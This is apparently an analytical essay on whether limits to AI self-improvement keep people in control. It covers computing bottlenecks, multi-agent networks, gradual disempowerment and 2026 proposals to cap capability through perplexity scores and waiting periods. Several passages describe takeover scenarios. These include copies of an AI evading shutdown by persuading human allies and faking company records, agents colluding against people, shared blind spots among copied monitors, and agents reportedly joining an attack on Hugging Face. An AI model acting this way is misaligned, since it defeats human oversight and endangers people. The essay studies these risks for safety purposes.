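The probability of a hypothesis after seeing data depends on how well it predicted the data and on its prior, which is how probable it was beforehand. A system can make this calculation more accurate, but only until it is perfect. It can find faster algorithms, but its hardware sets a maximum speed. It can't improve the prior by reasoning, because the prior is by definition whatever bias it has before it learns from data. Better data would help, and Benthall sets no limit on how much, but the system has to get the data from the world. Software that predicts how patients will respond to a new drug can analyse old trials more cleverly, but eventually someone has to test the drug on patients.

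Accuracy and speed do have limits, but Benthall doesn't estimate how close any system is to them. The point about priors holds for one ideal reasoner but is weaker for a series of machines, since a system could build a successor whose starting assumptions reflect everything it had learned. Data and hardware can also be bought. A system that can't get a faster chip by rewriting its own software may be able to rent one, or its owners may rent one for it.

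Benthall accepts that the cost of data and hardware depends on the system's surroundings, and doesn't consider the argument decisive. The argument leads Benthall to suggest that regulators who control computing hardware and data storage may matter more to the future of AI than the people who design algorithms. A barrier created by regulators lasts as long as they maintain it.

### Power, tools and shared knowledge

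Even a system that did improve itself might gain little power by it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal" although both transformed society. They focus less on a system's intelligence than on its power to change its environment. They also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI's help. An assessment of whether an advanced system could defeat humanity should therefore assume that people would have good AI tools of their own.

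In slides based on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes four stages: the invention of a method, the building of products on it, their early adoption, and the slower adaptation of people and organisations. Language models are an invention, and an AI code editor is a product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and extreme personalisation of software might come later as people adapt. A better model doesn't automatically lead to the later stages.

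*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion piece, applies this to self-improvement. Many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. For example, improving a model doesn't give it a medical licence, a seat on a company's board or the password to a power station. The guide adds that such limits *should* lie outside the system, so they depend partly on what people choose to allow. It also says the framework may eventually need revision, so at most it supports the claim that these barriers are lasting, not that they are permanent.

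*AI is not normal technology* objects that AI could differ from earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms also does not delay what a system can do inside its developer's own data centre, where it may already have computing power and access to code. And the comparison with people who have AI tools assumes that the tools do what people ask. If the most capable system cannot be trusted, people opposing it have to rely on weaker ones.

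In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk), Grace (2022) questions how much individual intelligence helps. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average modern American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes most of his advantage to knowledge that other people accumulated and shared. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant John von Neumann working on it. On this view, a system somewhat cleverer than one person should contribute noticeably to a project of that size but could not replace everyone else on it.

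Differences in ability among living people also suggest that greater intelligence brings only limited power. Grace cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Money, allies and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and an AI system may have none of them. If it does paid work, the money may go to its owner. But the variation among humans is small compared with the gaps that Bostrom and Chalmers have in mind, so it is weak evidence about the effects of those larger gaps.

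Grace concedes that an AI system could probably take in humanity's written knowledge better than any person, and that many systems together might coordinate better than people do. Her point about Alice and Bob therefore counts against a brilliant system working alone, but not against a large, well-connected group of systems. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) contend in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that existing work answers her objections or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them.

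The ability that Bob has and Alice lacks is close to what Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, call "techne", a general ability to solve problems, including with the help of technology. They use "intelligence" for the cognitive capacity of an individual. Human techne has improved enormously over historical time, while intelligence has changed little. Techne also varies more from person to person than intelligence does. Jebari and Lundborg infer that if machines overtake human techne, they will do so over a prolonged period, and that human organisations could control them.

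On this view, a machine would surpass people with few tools and little training long before it surpassed the best-equipped organisations. But crossing that gap would take long only if the machine improved slowly. A system that learned from most of what people have written, and then got access to their equipment, might cross much of it quickly. People can also withhold the equipment, so here again the length of the delay depends on what they permit.

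### Planning in an unpredictable world

People might also keep control because extra intelligence helps least with long-range strategy. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, expect AI to surpass current human performance in software engineering, hacking and parts of science, but doubt it would have the same advantage in running a company or a country over many years. In weather forecasting, sophisticated models beat simple ones over a few days, but the advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer, until neither beats a rule of thumb. Barak and Edelman expect the same pattern in predictions about economies and societies.

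Barak and Edelman support this with the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors averaged 7.4, compared with 6.7 for chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees and 6.4 for members of parliament. Yet these chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers. But executives' average scores ranged from 5.8 in the smallest companies to 6.7 in the largest, so ability seems to matter somewhat. These scores also can't show how a mind far outside the human range would do the job.

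Barak and Edelman compare a long-term AI planner with people who have the help of short-term AI, meaning systems whose work, such as a bridge design or a program, can be judged when it is finished. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a firm run entirely by AI. They argue that humans would lose control only if AI with long-term goals were far more useful in several key areas than any AI without such goals. They claim that a long-term planner would have no great advantage over people with good tools, not that nobody could build one.

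One of their reasons is that long tasks are hard to train for. If a system gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, it completes 100 steps about 37% of the time but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. At a fixed error rate, the chance of success still falls exponentially with the number of steps. But developers can lower the error rate or reward partial progress, and they have since trained language models to carry out much longer tasks than were possible when Barak and Edelman wrote.

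A reader's comment under the essay points out that an AI needs only one kind of long-range plan that gives it a significant advantage, so the sceptic has to rule out every kind. Sotala's chess player, who wins by responding better rather than by foreseeing the whole game, is another problem for the sceptic. Barak and Edelman can answer that people would have equally good short-term AI to help them respond. But then their argument holds only while people's tools keep up with the AI, even if the world always remains unpredictable.

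### How long is long enough

In Bostrom's race between two projects, the rival is six months behind the leader. If a bottleneck stretched the leader's last three months to seven, the rival would reach the crossover point before the leader finished. Those four extra months might be enough to stop one project from getting so far ahead, but they would not keep people in control if neither project could control its own system. For that, the bottleneck would have to last until people had found a reliable way to supervise such systems or had agreed not to build them.

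*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a middle position. It judges the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could, within a short time, change what models can do in ways that matter for safety. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If that took five years, progress would be 20 times as fast as usual, which is still far short of Bostrom's infinity at 18 months. Even at that rate, a law that took two years to pass would come into force after 40 years' worth of technological change.

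Thorstad raises the possibility that, if the danger is distant, people should leave it to later generations, who will know more and have more money to spend on it. Waiting makes sense if people can tell roughly how long the obstacles will hold. But his reasons for expecting growth to slow don't provide a date, and people who postponed the work might not find out that a bottleneck had gone until a system had passed it.

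## The view that one system is the wrong thing to measure

Bostrom and Thorstad disagree about how capable a self-improving system would become. Other writers expect advanced AI to consist of many systems, and think that tests of any one of them will miss what matters. Some think this would be more dangerous than a lone superintelligence and others think it would be safer, mainly because they disagree about what the systems would do together.

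### Numbers in place of superiority

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems no more capable than people could overpower humanity if there were enough of them. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level system will have the hardware to run a huge number of copies.

His estimate adapts figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumes training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. Dividing the two gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of work. If training took a year, the same hardware could run 300 million copies at once for a year afterward. That is over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, reserves included, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

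The number of copies depends on the ratio of the computation used to train the system to the computation needed to run a copy, and both are very uncertain. Karnofsky's estimate for running a copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. With her figure and the same training computation, there would be 30 million copies, still more than ten times the size of the US armed forces. If training took only 10²⁷ operations, the training hardware could run only about 300,000 copies for a year at Karnofsky's figure, but many more organisations could afford to build a system. Karnofsky expects the number of copies to grow from any starting point, because they could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently.

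Karnofsky thinks the copies would look for places where nobody could switch off their servers, for instance by persuading human allies to rent property for them, or by faking the records of a company that believes its AI is doing its job. He also doubts that running only a few copies would keep people safe, because as long as anybody can rent large amounts of computing power, one system that broke into enough servers could start making copies of itself.

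Karnofsky assumes that the copies cooperate against humanity and leaves the reasons to other essays. If they did, the control threshold for each system would fall to roughly human level, and a ceiling just above human ability would not protect anyone. But 300 million copies would not be 300 million times as powerful as one. Copies that trade on the same markets would compete for the same profits, and copies that design weapons would need factories and materials, so they would run into the bottlenecks that Thorstad describes. A large number of copies can make up for a lack of superior ability only where the work can be divided, and experiments would have to show how far that is true for AI agents.

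### Capability that belongs to the network

Each of Karnofsky's copies can do whatever a person can do from a computer. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) does not require even this much of any single system. It describes "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform a task, such as translating texts or designing aircraft. One of these services is developing new ones, so the collection can come to do almost anything even though no single system in it can.

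Drexler argues that AI can improve recursively without any system rewriting itself. As AI advances, machines will take over more and more human tasks, including those that make up AI research, so each advance will speed up the next. Benthall's limits on what a system can change about itself would not stop this process, because the research effort as a whole can collect new data, buy chips and train replacements.

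Drexler uses translation to show that a very capable service need not be dangerous. A superb translation system might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and engineering, but it would still only turn one text into another. Training it for quality and efficiency would focus all that knowledge on the text.

On this view, the main thing to measure is the share of AI research that machines perform, which Drexler calls a leading indicator of faster progress. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday is a rough measure of this kind. The limit then applies to the whole research process rather than to a single system. An evaluator who finds that no existing service can design a virus has learned little if the process could produce such a service next month.

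The industry only partly matches Drexler's picture. Companies build a few broad models and put each to many uses, and an owner who wants an AI to earn money with little supervision has a reason to pay for one agent that handles everything. Drexler thinks such agents would add nothing substantial that services couldn't provide. He acknowledges that the services could help bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build.

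In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that can perform any task people can routinely perform. They suggest that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. In their example, one agent takes on a financial report and divides up the work. A second agent searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trend. The first then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

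A single model in a harness that lets it search, read documents and run code could write the same report, so the difference between one system and four depends largely on where one draws the system boundary. The patchwork hypothesis also relies on gaps in individual models' abilities, which are shrinking. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models could not reliably complete software tasks that would take a person three hours. The evaluation organisation METR has since put one model at 16 hours or more.

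Their economic argument is more durable. Most businesses don't need the best model for most tasks, so cheap specialist agents can find customers even when one expensive model can do everything. Standard protocols let these agents find one another and pass on work. Better software for distributing tasks among them could then suddenly make the network more capable, even if no individual agent changed.

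Tomašev and colleagues propose tracking the hardest tasks that the most capable groups of agents can complete, and how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities. They would also map which agents interact with each other, to see whether some are forming a stable, closely connected core. There may be no clear moment at which a patchwork of agents becomes generally intelligent, so they want evaluators to follow trends as well as thresholds. They would keep some alarm levels secret, because agents could learn to stay just below a published one.

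In safety testing, upper estimates for individual agents do not add up to an upper estimate for the group. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) calls this a gap between checking each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system. Closing it requires someone who can observe the agents' dealings with one another. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose a "sandbox economy", a marketplace for agents with monitored links to the outside. According to the paper, a marketplace that instead arises unplanned and has fully open borders amounts to agents taking part in the ordinary human economy, where no single observer sees everything.

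Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, doubt that a single mind was ever the right unit to measure. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the wider economy, but the accounting system worked. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents. If human intelligence is already collective, then definitions like Chalmers's are wrong to compare a machine with the most intelligent individual human.

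Evans and colleagues also cite their research on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. On hard problems, these steps often read like a debate among several perspectives. The researchers amplified this pattern and concluded that it explains the models' better accuracy. But the debate takes place inside one model, which an evaluator can test like any other. If a single system can contain the useful part of a society, the fact that intelligence is social is not a reason to think a single system won't dominate.

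Evans and colleagues want AI developers to draw on a century of research into how team size, hierarchy and the division of roles affect what groups achieve. They also want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. They propose no particular metric, however, and their historical argument rests on a few very different cases and doesn't show how to predict how capable a given mixture of people and machines will be.

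### Losing control without a winner

A network that acts together could still have a control threshold. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of control in which no AI system seeks power and no group of systems acts as one. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of national income, and household spending about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, and they need soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

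If AI does most of the work, this dependence weakens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which can give their citizens less attention. People might stay rich for a time through investments or government payments while losing influence over what the economy produces. In a worse case, AI-run industries would outbid them for land and energy until they could no longer afford necessities.

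Kulveit and colleagues argue that government protection from such an economy can shift the burden from one institution to another. If a state taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, for example, citizens can afford food, but they depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence the state before it acts, as tobacco companies did for decades.

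To detect the process, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money these systems spend without supervision. They also suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand the law. None of these numbers describes the capability of a system, since two countries could use identical models and have very different scores.

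On this view, a threshold for one system largely stops applying, though capability still matters. For people to lose their influence, machines have to become cheaper or better than them in nearly all the roles on which that influence depends. Each job therefore has its own threshold, which depends on price as well as skill, and no system has to be able to defeat anybody. A cap on the most capable system would prevent this outcome only if it also kept AI from competing for most paid work.

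Andrew Critch made a related argument in 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which tells several stories of human extinction with no single culprit. A "robust agent-agnostic process" is one that continues largely unchanged whichever agents carry out its parts. His clearest examples are wars and economies. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea and posts as tkgilbert, explains that an observer can learn more from the structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies, unions or effective regulators, than from the conduct of particular firms.

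In a later version by Critch and Stuart Russell, which Kulveit and colleagues quote, companies automate their operations to work faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies for the same reason. Eventually these companies form a "production web" that needs neither human workers nor human customers and has no business reason to protect people. Shutting down one company would leave a gap in the market for another to fill. In 2024 Critch gave a personal estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will go extinct through a gradual handover of this kind.

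If every company's AI did what the company's owners wanted, the owners could take their profits and buy food. The story therefore works only if owners lose control of their companies, perhaps because each board lets its AI act without consulting it, to keep up with rivals whose boards already do. Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure and think firms with strict human oversight will fall behind. Drexler holds that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. Both could be right in different industries. A trading firm loses money if a person has to approve every order, but a manufacturer can spend a week deciding where to build a factory and lose almost nothing.

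People might also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down. Societies respond to what people expect as well as to what has happened. Customers who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and people who expect to lose their livelihoods to AI may organise long before that happens. Jedlička expects this to produce conflicts that could redirect or reverse the process.

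Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist. They answer that those who refuse to use AI will lose ground to those who use it. This is plausible for a single company or country, but less convincing for a political movement that changes the rules for all companies at once. Jedlička shows that a smooth decline is only one of many possible paths, but gives no reason to think that people would usually win the conflicts.

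### Rivals that check one another

The economist Robin Hanson considers a world of many competing systems comparatively safe, though he thinks it could grow fast. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as saying that the world economy, which now doubles every 15 years, may some day double every few months. Doubling every three months would mean 16-fold growth in a year. But Hanson observes that individual innovations are typically tiny compared with the world economy. Everyone could therefore grow this fast without any one project getting far ahead.

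In such a world, Hanson would limit the harm from AI the way people limit the harm from companies. *Can't we limit damage from AI systems in the same ways* explains that a manufacturer whose robots hurt people loses customers and has to pay damages, so it learns to make safer robots. A system that tried to seize power would also have to overpower, all together, other companies and governments with AI of their own and property to defend. The control threshold would then rise as everyone's systems improved, so progress in AI would not by itself bring a takeover closer.

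Lawsuits and competition can limit damage only while courts and markets function. *Can't we limit damage from AI systems in the same ways* points out that nobody can switch to a rival product after the first one has dismantled the army and the courts. It adds that progress may come in occasional large jumps, which would let the leader get far ahead. Hanson's case is therefore strongest if advances are small and spread quickly.

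People might fare badly even if growth is peaceful. Hanson expects them to live well on what they own as long as the law protects their property. *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* replies that keeping humans alive will become less and less profitable compared with other uses of resources, and notes that farming societies displaced nomads by force. A commenter on that essay asks what would stop sufficiently powerful AI systems from changing the law, and adds that people already get tricked into legal deals that harm them. Rival systems may protect property in general but not the property of those who contribute least.

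The idea of a balance of power also assumes that the systems remain rivals. Karnofsky argues that if AI systems have goals that differ from people's and are willing to work together, what matters is their combined number and resources compared with humanity's, not how many companies own them. Drexler believes that collusion is fragile and that people can easily disrupt it. But Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high by reacting to the market, without exchanging messages. In July 2026, according to METR, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another joined in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

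Systems can also fail together without colluding. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents may be copies of a single model, which makes it easier for them to work together. It also makes them worse at catching each other's mistakes. Suppose three AI monitors each miss one attack in ten. If their failures are independent, all three miss only one attack in a thousand. If they are copies with identical blind spots, the second and third catch nothing that the first missed, so one attack in ten still gets through.

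Partial independence helps less than one might expect. If half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot shared by all three, about one attack in twenty gets past them, and adding ten more monitors with the same blind spot would hardly change that. Evans and colleagues want governments to use AI systems with deliberately different values to audit those of companies and of other branches of government. Giving an auditor different instructions may not make it independent if it runs on the same underlying model as the system it audits. A market with a thousand AI companies could have only three or four independent checks if nearly all the companies rent their models from the same few developers.

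## The view that people should set the limit

If nearly all companies rent their models from a few developers, a limit that those developers accept would cover most of the market. People who want such a limit dispute the fourth premise of the finite argument, that nothing halts the improvements before a system reaches the control threshold. They don't need a barrier that no intelligence could overcome, but they have to choose what to limit, find a way to measure it, and keep every capable developer from exceeding the limit.

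In November 2026, two leading AI companies made proposals of this kind. OpenAI wants to limit how far AI gets ahead of people, while Anthropic puts more weight on how fast AI advances.

### How far ahead of people

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November under the names of its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They propose two principles for standards that all developers would share. The first would limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and this limit could rise as human abilities grow and confidence in safety techniques increases. The second would require developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

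OpenAI wants the limit set relative to people even for a perfectly aligned system, meaning one that does what people intend. It argues that something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. Whether this follows depends on what control requires. A perfectly aligned system would presumably stop when told to. But suppose it drafts a national budget so intricate that no minister can work out the effects. The ministers can reject the budget, but they can't tell whether they should, so they will probably approve whatever the system drafts. This differs from patients trusting surgeons whose work they don't understand, because other doctors can judge a surgeon, and no human could judge a system far beyond everyone.

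OpenAI doesn't say whether "human abilities" include what people can do with AI tools. If they do, each improvement in the tools would raise the limit on the next system. Otherwise, the limit would rise mainly with confidence in safety, since, as Jebari and Lundborg point out, human intelligence has changed little over historical time.

OpenAI gives no figure for the limit and no penalty for exceeding it. The proposal also does not specify what governments would do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Altman calls the proposal a "high-level idea" in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces. He expects monitoring and alignment to hold progress back first, and thinks society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

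OpenAI wants shared standards because caution puts a company at a disadvantage when it acts alone. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, without knowing whether its rivals were following comparable standards.

### A score for predicting text

Eight days before that statement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a number on which developers could base a limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he describes AI development as two steps. Developers first pretrain a model to predict a huge body of text, and then use prompting and further training to draw out the abilities this created. He would measure the first step by log-perplexity, the model's average error in predicting text that it did not see in training:

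*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁)

The text consists of *N* tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, given all the tokens before it. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. Their product is 10%, so *L* is −(ln 0.1)/3, or about 0.77. A model that was certain of every correct token would have an *L* of 0. Perplexity is *e* to the power *L*, here about 2.15, as if the model were choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens each time.

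Microsoft soon published a score for its own model, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's test set. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the announcement by Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman. The third column of the table below converts each score into the geometric mean probability that the model gave to the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities or comparison |
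|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% | Similar score to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
| A later OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further major abilities that Pachocki expects but can't specify |

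Only about ten percentage points separate the model behind the first ChatGPT from one that solves problems mathematicians had left open.

Pachocki prefers this score to ordinary tests because it stays useful for longer. Most modern tests would be pointless for GPT-2, and GPT-4 had nearly exhausted the tests of its predecessors. The score also works regardless of how much of the research AI does. He thinks AI could bring a burst of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as sudden as the one he saw in mathematics. He doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up. So far, he attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation.

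He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone might be a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. PYMNTS points out that he doesn't say what the first limit should be or give a date.

### What the score leaves out

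Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses in the measure. The first is that laboratories are hard to compare because they use different test sets and training data. OpenAI measures its scores on its own internal code. He also notes that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities because of their training data. Under a cap, a developer could exploit this by leaving most code out of pretraining and teaching it to the model later.

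Developers also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each have a total error of 2.4 on the same 12 bytes of text, but the text is three tokens for one model and four for the other. Their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 0.6, although they predict the text equally well. Microsoft avoided this problem by using the same tokens as OpenAI. For other developers, Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte, which converts the total error to bits and divides it by the number of bytes in the text. Both models would then score about 0.29. Developers would still have to agree on which text to use.

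Another weakness is that the score doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Pachocki accepts that this was not clear in advance. A regulator who chose 0.70 as the limit therefore could not know whether a dangerous ability would appear at 0.72. Mowshowitz adds that the score and mathematical ability may have improved together only because everything about the models was improving. PYMNTS also reports that Google DeepMind researchers warn that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. For example, a model that has learned a popular misconception may be very good at predicting text that repeats it.

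The score also does not measure progress made after pretraining. Reasoning step by step greatly increases what a model can do, but Pachocki says it does not lower perplexity. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. The score would not reflect a better harness or a larger computing budget either, so a cap on perplexity must be combined with limits on those or with tests of the complete system.

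The fourth weakness is that nobody knows the lowest possible score. A programmer might call a variable "total" or "sum", and no model can always predict which. The lowest possible score is therefore above zero, and it sets a ceiling on how well any system can predict that particular text.

If the floor is 0.60, a model that scores 0.76 can improve by at most 0.16, and reaching 0.70 would close 38% of that gap. If the floor is 0.30, the same improvement would close only 13%. Pachocki expects smaller gains in the score to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. Developers who agreed to let models improve from 0.76 to 0.70 could therefore be allowing a large leap or a modest one without knowing which.

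The same uncertainty affects a series of limits. Developers who stopped for a safety review at 0.72, 0.68 and 0.64 might think of these as equal steps down from 0.76. With a floor of 0.60, the steps would close 25%, 33% and 50% of the gap remaining before each one. With a floor of 0.30, they would close 9%, 10% and 11%. These percentages show why equal steps in the score may not be equal steps in risk, although they don't measure capability. Even a model at the floor could become more capable through later training or better tools.

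Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test set is small. Ajeya Cotra, the researcher whose figures Karnofsky used and who now works at METR, calls perplexity a natural metric to track and to set limits on, and hopes other companies will publish theirs. A METR employee writing in a personal capacity as Tenobrus considers perplexity much better than computing power alone, because developers are learning to get more capability from the same computing. A cap on computing would miss those gains, but perplexity would reflect any that came from better pretraining.

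### Slowing the series down

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), was also published on 30 November. He considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also believes people can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But he wants development to slow down enough for safety work to keep up.

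Anthropic's CEO asks for a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and rules for "pacing the frontier". Under the pacing rules, regulators could stop the training or deployment of a model that reached a set level of capability without safety and security measures to match, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

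This resembles OpenAI's second principle, but Amodei has no equivalent of OpenAI's limit for perfectly aligned systems. If safeguards kept up, his rules would let capability rise indefinitely. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than either company. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

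The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a developer could not use a new and much more capable model for research on making its successors more capable. Amodei says AI can't yet build generation after generation without people but may soon be able to. If each generation took six months to build and all the work had to wait for the newest model, the waiting period would lengthen that to eight or nine months. If AI cut the work to one month, the total would be three or four. A 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, however fast the research became. In practice, developers could keep working with older models during the wait, so the slowdown would be smaller.

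A waiting period delays progress but does not set a level at which it must stop. In the earlier example, where each generation brings 70% as many doublings of capability as the last, the system passes a 10-fold threshold in the second generation. A single 90-day wait would postpone that by at most 90 days. The delay is useful if people use it to discover that the first model is dangerous, but then somebody needs the power to stop the second. Under Amodei's plan, the pacing rules would provide that power.

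Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait of its own. On the same assumptions, that would allow up to 26 generations a year, so for now it mainly gives researchers time to examine each model. The company has also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Smaller research projects continue, and Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

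Competition limits how long anyone can wait. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei considers a six-week wait substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at roughly six to 12 months. If an American law required a wait of 60 to 90 days for each generation of models and Chinese developers didn't wait too, three generations would add six to nine months of delay, which could use up much of that lead.

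### Limiting access and knowledge instead

A cap on intelligence may be aimed at the wrong target. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, wants people to concentrate on what systems can reach and what they know. Luuk divides a system's competence, meaning its power to affect the world, into three parts:

competence = *IKC* + *KC* + *C*

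*C* is the set of actions the system can carry out with its permissions and tools. Luuk calls this "control", and it is close to what Sharkey and colleagues call affordances. *K* is the knowledge the task requires, and *I* is intelligence, defined as skill at picking hypotheses that prove right. All three range from 0 to 1. The term *IKC* covers what the system achieves through new discoveries, *KC* what it can do by following known recipes, and *C* what access alone allows. For example, an official who knows nothing about dams can still flood a valley if he has the authority to open the gates.

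If *I* is 0.8 and the other two are 0.5, the total is 0.95. Halving intelligence reduces it by only about a tenth, but halving access reduces it by half. Halving access will always reduce the total more because *C* appears in every term. Luuk supports the formula with plausibility arguments and calls it schematic, so this calculation illustrates the claim but is not evidence for it.

Luuk also simulated systems that search for improvements by testing one hypothesis after another. The system picks the best available hypothesis with probability *β*, which represents intelligence. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability *r*, the share of hypotheses that are useful. Its chance of picking a useful one is therefore *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*. If one hypothesis in ten is useful, a system with a *β* of 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and one with a *β* of 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so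 the first is about five times as fast. As useful hypotheses become rarer, the first system's advantage rises toward a limit of nine times.

In Luuk's simulation, each test takes a fixed time regardless of the searcher's intelligence. A perfect searcher needed 9.4 units of time in the digital setting and 902 in the physical setting, where each test takes 100 times as long. Luuk concludes that a superintelligent system would still have to wait for experiments, which in many fields take months or years. But a cleverer researcher may find a quicker experiment or work out the answer from existing data, and the simulation allows neither. Luuk acknowledges that the simulation is not an empirical model of real AI systems.

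Adding compulsory approvals to the digital setting cut the more intelligent system's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Suppose one system needs 86 days for a task and another needs 10, making the second 8.6 times as fast. If each also has to wait 32 days for permission, they take 118 and 42 days, and the second is only 2.8 times as fast. Amodei's waiting period would likewise slow a fast research process proportionally more than a slow one.

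Luuk considers the objection that limiting intelligence might work better, since lowering *β* delayed progress substantially in every simulation. He replies that nobody can reduce a system's intelligence in time if it improves very fast, and that slower improvement also leaves time for restrictions on access and knowledge to work. This is a good argument against trying to weaken a system that is already running, but it is much less effective against OpenAI and Amodei, who want developers to stop before they train the system.

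Restrictions on access have a similar weakness. Luuk accepts that they can't stop a purely digital attack in which a system gets past the safeguards before anyone reacts. For critical actions, Luuk recommends physical keys and approval by several people. Luuk concedes that such restrictions would be futile if every complex system contained a fatal flaw and a superintelligence could always find it, but argues that superintelligence alone wouldn't make them futile, because the AI would also need the information and access to exploit the flaw in time.

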